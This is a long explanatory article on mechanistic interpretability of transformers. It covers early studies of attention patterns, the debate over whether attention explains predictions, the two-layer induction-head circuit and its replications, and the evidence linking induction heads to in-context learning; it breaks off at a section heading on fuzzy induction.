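# Induction heads and grokking: circuit analyses of how transformers learn

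## Attention patterns and how they were read before circuit analysis

Researchers have used induction heads and grokking to study how neural networks learn. An induction head is a component of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if the name "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Grokking is a jump in a network's performance on examples outside its training set, long after it has fit its training examples perfectly. Both involve a change in behaviour that seems sudden, and researchers tried to explain each change by finding the circuit behind it, meaning the group of connected components that together carry out one computation.

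This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, resembles working out how a compiled program works without its source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) continued the study. The reverse engineering of grokking began outside Anthropic, and some of the people involved had worked on induction heads or replicated the results.

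For some years before circuit analysis, researchers studied the internals of language models mostly by looking at attention patterns, and they disagreed about what these patterns showed.

### How a transformer processes text

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at each position and adds its result to it. This updated vector is called the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

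A transformer has two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

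An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. The match between the query at the current position and the key at another position determines how much the head attends to that other position. The value vector carries the information that the head moves from there to the current position.

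Take the text "the cat sat" and a head whose queries and keys have four entries. Suppose the query at "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 1), and the keys at "the", "cat" and "sat" are (1, 0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the query with each key entry by entry, and adding up the products, gives 2, 6 and 4. The head divides these by the square root of the number of entries, here 2, which leaves attention scores of 1, 3 and 2. Softmax does the rest. The powers of e are 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, their total is about 30.19, and so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the query at "cat" is (0, 2, 2, 0), the same steps give equal weights on "the" and "cat". The whole attention pattern is then:

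| Current position | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | – | – |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Each row sums to one. The blanks are there because a model that predicts the next token cannot attend to later tokens.

Besides computing the attention pattern, the head transforms the value at each position into a vector that it can add to the residual stream. Suppose these vectors have only two entries each and are (0, 3) for "the", (3, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". At "sat", the head adds 0.09 times the first vector, 0.67 times the second and 0.24 times the third, which is roughly (2.2, 0.5).

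Training sets the weight matrices that produce all these vectors. (A network's weights are its learned parameters, while attention weights are the numbers in the table.) Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for a language model is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when that probability is one half, 2.30 when it is one tenth, and zero when it is one. Researchers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training so that they can go back and see when something changed. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrinks parameters by 0.1 percent per step, a parameter that does nothing to lower the loss falls to about 37 percent of its size after 1,000 steps.

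### What the head surveys measured

Attention patterns are easy to extract and to draw as lines between words, with darker lines for stronger attention. BERT, a transformer from 2018, was one of the main models studied this way. It learns by filling in masked words, so its heads attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a BERT model and recorded the patterns of all 144 heads.

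Some of the heads were very simple. Four put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same with the next token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks where a passage ends, although an even spread would have given it about 1/64. Heads processing the separator attended almost entirely to separators, so they collected little from the text that could serve as a summary for other heads. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. For example, one head linked direct objects to their verbs but mostly attended to the separator at words that were not nouns. Small changes in the attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's output.

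"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) tested attention heads for grammar by treating each one as a parser that needs no training. The word that got the most attention counted as the head's answer, which was checked against sentences with hand-marked grammar. The baseline was a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The best head for direct objects was right 86.8 percent of the time, against 40.0 percent for the rule. For determiners such as "the", the figures were 94.3 and 51.7 percent. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates these results a little, though hardly by 40 points. The advantage was much smaller for other relations, such as nouns that modify nouns (70.4 against 70.2 percent), and no single head captured grammar as a whole. One head also linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time,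 compared with 69 percent for a small rule-based system.

Translation models contained similar heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They focused on the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice a neighbouring token, at least 90 percent of the time. They called a head syntactic if it beat a fixed-distance rule by at least 10 percent at identifying some grammatical relation. They also found a first-layer head that pointed to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token of a sentence in 66 percent of cases, excluding sentences made up only of very common words.

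A tidy attention pattern does not show that the model depends on the head. To test for dependence, researchers used ablation, which means removing or replacing a component and measuring how the model's performance changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in an English-to-French model. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and removing four of those eight improved it. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports that no single head made a significant difference in a summarisation model, including heads with a readable pattern.

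When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, quality held up until about 20 percent were gone from the translation model and 40 percent from BERT, then dropped sharply. The heads therefore do contribute, but ablating one measures only what the remaining heads cannot make up for. Michel and colleagues also repeated the removals at successive stages of training a smaller model. In the first two passes through the data, all heads mattered about equally, and a group of dispensable ones appeared only later. This was an early use of training history to study heads, an approach that the induction-head work later took much further.

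Voita and colleagues removed heads more gradually. They multiplied each head's output by a number, called a gate, and continued training with a penalty for each open gate, so the model could adapt as heads were removed. On the harder of two English–Russian data sets, they closed 38 of 48 encoder gates, and BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 0.15 points from about 30. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. This is decent evidence that readable heads matter more than the rest, but some functions moved to other heads during pruning, so the remaining heads did not always keep their original functions.

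### Whether attention explains a prediction

The surveys were meant to find out what heads had learned. Many other researchers used attention more ambitiously, to show why a model had made a particular decision. A typical figure showed a film review with the heavily weighted words shaded, to suggest that those words had produced the model's decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and that changing those weights should change the prediction. On their account, if the prediction stays the same, the alternative weights explain it as well as the original ones, and the shaded figure shows only one of several possible explanations.

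Jain and Wallace mostly studied recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks process a text word by word in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. They were trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. To test agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by how strongly the output responded to each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a set of sports postings. It was similarly weak when they measured each word's influence by deleting it. In simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement rose to around 0.65 on both data sets. The difference may arise because a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words together before attention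 is applied, so a large weight at the position of "waste" applies to a vector that also contains information about the words around it.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would produce different predictions. They held the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and the prediction often hardly changed. They then searched for the most different weights that would change a classification output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and at most 0.69, and for many texts they got close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", but the output was effectively the same. In diabetes diagnosis, however, changing the weights did change the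 answer when the model had found evidence of the disease in a patient's notes, presumably because only a few words carried the evidence.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a model's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the largest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84 to 90 percent of cases across four data sets, neither removal changed the model's decision. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of an input's importance to the model.

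Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak agreement but disputed the argument from alternative weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and picked new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced those weights. They also found it unsurprising that many weightings give the same result when an average review has 179 words and the output is a single number. And they argued that attention might offer an explanation even if it is not the only one.

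Wiegreffe and Pinter found that forcing attention to be uniform barely changed accuracy on two news data sets, so those tasks could not provide evidence for or against attention as an explanation. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that alone. It varied surprisingly little on short film-review sentences but a lot on negative diabetes cases, which makes the alternative attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less striking.

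Their fairest test was to train a whole second model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, up to a point. On full-length film reviews the second model reached an average divergence of 0.41 with no loss of accuracy, and pushing on towards the maximum cost about two points. On the short review sentences it could go to 0.62 almost for free. Wiegreffe and Pinter then handed various sets of attention weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it classified (1 is a perfect score):

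| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, and outside the anaemia task the alternative weights were much worse guides. This shows that the original weights carry information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the original model's prediction came from those words.

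Much of the remaining disagreement was about what "explanation" meant. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They conceded that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises the more practical objection that there is little reason to use attention to rank input words by importance when other methods were built for that purpose. Clark and colleagues had already avoided the dispute, since a head that tracks direct objects is an interesting finding about BERT even if a given prediction doesn't use it. A later review, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), judges that the debate was never conclusively settled, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) still warns that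 attention weights show routing, not how a model uses information.

### What the weights leave out

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a head multiplies each attention weight by a transformed value vector, which can be large or small. Both camps had mostly overlooked this. In "the cat sat", suppose the vector for "cat" were (0.1, 0) instead of (3, 0). Despite its weight of 0.67, "cat" would then contribute a vector of length 0.07, while "the", with a weight of only 0.09, would contribute one of length 0.27.

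Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator token gets large attention weights but has small vectors, so heads collect little from it, much as Clark's group had suspected. Common words also contribute less because their vectors are shorter. Vector length rose strongly with a word's rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight was almost unrelated to rarity (0.06).

A vector's length does not show what the vector does. A long vector from "cat" might make the word "cat" more likely to come next, mark the subject as singular, or pass on something that an earlier layer had left at that position. The experiments on explanation could not separate these cases, because they changed the attention weights and then looked only at the final prediction. In 2020, neither side had answered what a head does with the position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues later split each head's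 parameters into a part that decides where it attends (the QK circuit) and a part that decides what it writes (the OV circuit).

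## What an induction head is and how its two-layer circuit works

Elhage and colleagues worked out this split on very small models. They trained transformers with zero, one or two attention layers, usually with 12 heads per layer, and tried to read the computation directly from the weights. They left out the MLP layers, which they had made little progress understanding. This is a big simplification, but it let them write a model's whole output as a sum of matrix products and study each term separately.

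### Two circuits in every head

Each head has four weight matrices. Q, K and V produce its queries, keys and values from the residual stream x, and O converts the values into what the head writes. Leaving out the constant that divided the scores in the "the cat sat" example, the score that position i gives to position j is:

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

With aᵢⱼ as the resulting attention weights, the head adds this vector at position i, summed over the current and earlier positions:

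output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

Q and K act only through their product QᵀK, and O and V only through OV. A head therefore has two working parts, although programmers store it as four matrices because running it that way takes much less compute.

In a one-layer model, a head reads only token embeddings, so both parts can be written in terms of tokens. Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and U the matrix that turns final vectors into logits. The QK circuit is then EᵀQᵀKE, and the OV circuit is UOVE. Each is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another. An entry in the OV table is how much a token, if it gets all the attention, raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for a person to keep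 in mind.

To show why the tables can be read separately, Elhage and colleagues imagined running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. If "Ralph" adds 4 to some logit when it gets all the attention, it adds 2 when it gets half, regardless of why it got that attention. The earlier experiments on attention as explanation had no table of these effects.

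### What one layer can learn

A model with no attention layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer lets it also learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, three-token patterns in which an earlier token, at any distance, and the current token together change the odds of the next one. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", then "nes" becomes more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

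A single head can't store arbitrary three-token patterns. Its QK table covers pairs of current and earlier tokens, and its OV table covers pairs of earlier and next tokens, but neither covers all three. Suppose a head has learned to help predict "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Both "in" and "at" give "keep" half of their attention, and "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Both logits therefore rise by 2 after either "in" or "at", so the head also boosts "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind. They considered the tradeoff good for the model overall, and saw tracing these errors to the weights as an early example of explaining a model's mistakes.

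Most heads in the one-layer models copied, meaning they raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect this automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large excess of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

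Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, where attending to the first changes the two logits by −1 and +2, and attending to the second changes them by −3 and +4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues knew about such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as good evidence of copying on average.

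### How heads in different layers combine

In a two-layer model, the heads in the second layer can use what the first layer has written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Take one first-layer head, and let eⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j and pⱼ the vector that this head adds there. The score of a second-layer head then has four terms:

| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
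| eᵢᵀQᵀKeⱼ | The two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model |
| pᵢᵀQᵀKeⱼ | What the earlier head wrote at the current position, with the token at j (Q-composition) |
| eᵢᵀQᵀKpⱼ | The current token, with what the earlier head wrote at j (K-composition) |
| pᵢᵀQᵀKpⱼ | What the earlier head wrote at both positions (Q- and K-composition together) |

V-composition, by contrast, changes what information a head moves but not its attention pattern. If a head in each of two layers attends to the previous token, the pair can carry information forward two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They expected virtual heads to matter in large models, although removing the contribution of these heads made little difference in the two-layer model.

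"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" initially reported only one substantial kind of composition in the two-layer model it covered in most detail, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The code behind the paper's composition diagram turned out to have a bug. The corrected diagram still shows this K-composition, but two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

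### The circuit on four tokens

The second-layer heads were induction heads, and the first-layer head was a previous-token head. In the text A B C A, B followed the first A, so a model that predicts repetition should output B next.

The previous-token head works first. At each position it attends one step back and writes which token it found there, using directions in the residual stream that the token's own embedding mostly leaves free. The position of B now also carries the information "comes after A". An induction head in the second layer then forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from this added information. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0:

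| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score | Attention from the second A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (no earlier token) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | comes after A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | comes after B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | comes after C | 0 | 0.017 |

The score of 4 becomes e^4 ≈ 54.6, and the score at each of the other three positions becomes 1, so B receives 54.6/57.6, or about 95 percent, of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the attended tokens by raising their logits. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, B gains 4.74, C gains 0.09, and A gains 0.17 from its two positions together. If the vocabulary contains only these three tokens and nothing else affects their logits, the model predicts B with a probability of about 98 percent.

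A real head has to do this among many more positions. Elhage and colleagues' models could take in 2,048 tokens, and a single score of 4 among 2,047 zeros would get less than 3 percent of the attention. To get 95 percent, the match would need a score of about 10.6. When there is no match, the head attends mostly to a special token at the start of the text, which has little effect because its value vector is small. The separator token played a similar role in BERT.

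*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an everyday example. After a bare "N", OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 predicts continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

The previous-token head also has to find the previous position. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart they are. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examines two previous-token heads that use this encoding and whose queries and keys are almost the same at every position. The fast-rotating pairs line up when the key is exactly one step back. The slow pairs barely rotate and subtract a similar amount at every distance, which pushes the attention scores at all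 other distances below zero. Removing the fast pairs lowered one head's previous-token score from nearly 1 to 0.08, while removing the slow pairs lowered it to 0.75.

In an attention plot, the induction head's pattern would be informative, since it points at the token the model is about to predict. The previous-token head would seem only to look one step back, and earlier surveys had found many such heads and labelled them positional. Only the K-composition shows that the induction head depends on the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change, could miss this too. At an attention weight of 0.95, a small rise in the score changes the weight by only about 0.05 times as much, compared with 0.25 times at a weight of 0.5. The earlier A could therefore look unimportant even though B gets its attention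 only because A comes before it.

### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head should attend from the last A to B in the text A B C A, but not in D B C A. In a one-layer model, the score between the last A and B depends only on those two tokens and perhaps their positions, so it is the same in both texts. The attention weight on B can still change, because softmax divides by a total that includes the first token, but this change does not indicate that B came after an A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same point, noting that B and the second A share no information at the start.

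One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases. Many vocabularies have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attended from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". This works because the attended token contains the whole name, but the model must learn an entry for each such name. An induction head, by contrast, can repeat token pairs that never occurred in training.

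One layer can sometimes perform induction, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that can do it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) concludes from this that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can handle texts of every length. This is consistent with the training experiments in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), where models had to find a match in a sequence and copy what came after it. One-layer models failed, while two-layer models developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

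Two layers can also match more than one token. Elhage and colleagues saw other two-layer models form heads that attend slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can check a longer stretch of text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can match any fixed number of preceding tokens; an earlier construction used three.

### Two definitions

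Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. No model would have seen this text, and knowledge of which words usually go together is no help in predicting it. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If the account is right, the K-composition term should give high scores to identical tokens and the OV circuit should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was very clearly true of all the induction heads. The team considered whether the test was circular, since they had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong K-composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and it doesn't show what the OV circuit does.

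These tests correspond to two definitions of an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a behavioural one. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention the head gives to that token. The mechanistic definition requires the head's weights to show K-composition with a previous-token head and an OV circuit with mostly positive eigenvalues.

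In the small attention-only models, the two definitions applied to the same heads. The 2022 study used the behavioural one because it also covered large models with MLP layers, whose weights are much harder to analyse. This was sensible for a study of whether induction heads drive in-context learning, the improvement in predictions that comes from information in the prompt. But a high behavioural score in a large model does not show that the head works like the one in the two-layer model. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by an interpretability researcher, reports that many people wrongly believed the mechanism in larger models was already known. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* also finds that people often conflate the two definitions.

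The behavioural test also doesn't show how a head chooses among several earlier successors of the current token. A random sequence with one repeat usually contains only one, but ordinary text may contain several. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the most recent successor, others prefer the first, and some take into account what came before the current token. The post on common confusion also describes heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that depend heavily on context but score low on the induction test.

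### Other routes to the same behaviour

A head can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. The 2022 study reported evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use "pointer arithmetic", which relies on positions instead of shifted tokens. GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, so heads can copy that information from one token to another.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a circuit that involves no previous-token head. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, 1, to position 4. The induction head uses this copied position, shifted by one, in its query, so it attends to position 2, which holds B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head has changed the query at the current position. Elhage and colleagues'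 models could not do this because they added position information only when computing queries and keys, never to the residual stream.

A pointer-arithmetic head passes the behavioural test and copies B like any other induction head. It fails the mechanistic definition above but meets the looser one in the post on behavioural and mechanistic definitions, which allows either Q- or K-composition. The looser definition seems more useful to me as a name for a family of mechanisms, but it doesn't identify which circuit a head uses.

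It is unclear how common pointer arithmetic is in GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how the smallest GPT-2 handles sentences in which one of two names is repeated and the model has to supply the other. It uses path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection with the signal from a different sentence and measures the effect on the answer. The induction heads' keys depended mainly on two previous-token heads, as in the two-layer circuit. Path patching their queries had no significant effect, so this task showed no sign of pointer arithmetic.

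Masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions using the text on both sides, use a third route. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so there is no current token from which to form a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) shows how these models get around this by combining Q- and K-composition. In the sequence A B C A [mask], a first-layer head writes "comes after A" at both the mask and B, and the induction head matches the two. Other heads in these models do the same with the next token instead of the previous one.

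### Replications

Two outside researchers published replications alongside the 2022 study. One of them, Tom Lieberum, applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. He found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. In one head of the largest GPT-2 model, almost every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. This shows that the behaviour is not limited to Anthropic's models, but Lieberum did not test which circuit produced it.

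Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the result with removing the head altogether. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.10 and the idealised version raises it by only 0.001, the idealised version recovers 99 percent of the difference. Scherlis got this 99 percent figure for the previous-token head by making it attend to exactly the previous token. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form A B ... A recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent, which left roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained by these rules.

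Redwood researchers later ran a stricter test, described in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They replaced every input that the standard account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the loss would stay the same. They measured the loss only on predictions after tokens for which induction is usually helpful. It was 0.160 for the unmodified model and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. Replacing only the supposedly irrelevant inputs gave a loss of about 0.194, so the standard account recovered only 35 percent of the difference.

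Testing the parts of the account one at a time showed that it was weakest on queries. Values that came only from the token embeddings recovered 90 percent and keys that came only from the previous-token head recovered 79 percent, but queries that came only from the embeddings recovered 51 percent. The 79 percent is consistent with Scherlis's 99 percent because he changed only the previous-token head's attention, whereas this test also removed everything the induction heads' keys received from other heads.

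Much of the missing part came from first-layer heads that attend mainly to copies of the current token. These heads add a transformed version of that token to the residual stream, and the induction heads use it in their queries. The induction heads also respond to the last three tokens, not just one. An account that included both facts, and treated those first-layer heads as always attending to the current token, recovered 86 percent. Leaving the attention of those heads and the previous-token head unchanged raised this to 91 percent but made the explanation less specific.

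## Do induction heads account for most in-context learning?

The two-layer circuit explains how a transformer can repeat a sequence it has just processed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposes the much broader hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers.

Literal repetition could hardly account for most in-context learning, so the hypothesis relies on fuzzy induction, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones. The Anthropic team proposed that large models contain circuits that complete A* B* ... A with B, where A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B. These circuits would use the same mechanism as the two-layer one, or a similar one. For example, after the line "July lion: 0", such a circuit could complete "March frog:" with 0, because both lines pair a month with an animal.

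The team made six arguments, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations. They considered their evidence strong for small attention-only models, but for large models they had mostly correlations. They called their overall case "preliminary and indirect".

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in two ways. Many mean few-shot learning, which became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, the model should answer "small". Others mean that a model's loss is lower on later tokens in a text, because the model has more context to use.

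The Anthropic team measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in a text. This measure doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of tasks, but it can't isolate any particular ability. Their score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, and the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

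The team expected falling loss to go along with few-shot ability on average. Much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

### An abrupt change early in training

The first argument is about timing. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stays below 0.15 nats at first, rises to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, and then hardly changes. In the small models, the rise comes between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens. Over 75 percent of the final score forms during this window. Before this point in training, the loss largely stops improving after the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it keeps falling past that token.

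Induction heads form in the same window, when their prefix-matching scores rise abruptly. The training loss curve also has a small bump where the loss falls faster, which is visible even though the curve averages over many thousands of tokens. The team called these changes together a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, have no bump and never develop much in-context learning.

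The team also checked which predictions changed, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Models got much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction explains this second result, but a general improvement in language ability would not.

Still, induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because they share a cause. The team's main worry was that models might be learning a general ability to combine heads from different layers during this window. This could produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that also lower the loss late in a text. The timing is also coarse for large models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly saved at doubling intervals, so changes that look simultaneous could have happened at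 quite different times.

The in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats after the phase change, but the loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the same improvement later in the context has to come from predictions that are probably harder. Other mechanisms could take over from induction heads without visibly changing the score. For this reason, the team thought their argument was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

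The score is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The team did not explain why. The score may miss much of few-shot learning, because GPT-3's developers had found that few-shot learning improves with model size.

### Moving the change with smeared keys

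To go beyond observation, the team altered the architecture so that induction would no longer need a previous-token head. Each head could mix neighbouring keys by itself:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and k′ⱼ is the "smeared" key that replaces it. Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

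Suppose the text is D A B C A, and the query from the last A scores 8 against an ordinary key for A and 0 against all others. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at B is one tenth B and nine tenths A, so it scores 7.2. The two positions that hold A score 0.8 each, and D and C score 0. After softmax, B gets 99.5 percent of the attention, so the model can find it with only one layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and developed in-context learning, unlike ordinary one-layer models. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training. Because the change moved while the learning-rate schedule stayed the same, the schedule alone cannot determine its timing. The schedule had been a possible confound in the small models, whose learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

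The experiment also narrows down the shared cause. A one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers, so the change doesn't require composition in general. Matching on the previous token seems to be enough. But the team tested smeared keys only in models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning, but acknowledged that larger models might have other mechanisms.

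### Removing heads from small models

The team's strongest evidence comes from ablation. In each small model, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and made the other heads reuse their attention patterns from a normal run. This measures the effect of the information a head passes on, but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant in this test even if the induction heads depend on it.

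In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. The team's explanation was that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context makes more of a difference, so the score can rise even though the model predicts worse.

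The results were similar in small models with MLP layers, but the team trusted them less. An MLP layer might combine information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing a single head would understate its importance. Removing a head could also disrupt an MLP layer that did not really need it, which would overstate the head's importance. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on the score, and the team did not know why.

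*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives another reason not to overlook MLP layers. It measures in-context learning in eight small open models with an artificial copying task. In the smallest member of Pythia, a family of openly available models, removing the top induction head changed the score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth changed it by 2.16. The comparison is uneven because a whole MLP layer is much bigger than one head. Still, even for copying, a head's importance doesn't show that attention accounts for most in-context learning.

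The Anthropic team did not run ablations on its large models. The number of heads and the compute needed for each run both grow with model size, so the team estimated that a full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much compute for a model 1,000 times larger.

### Fuzzy induction in a large model

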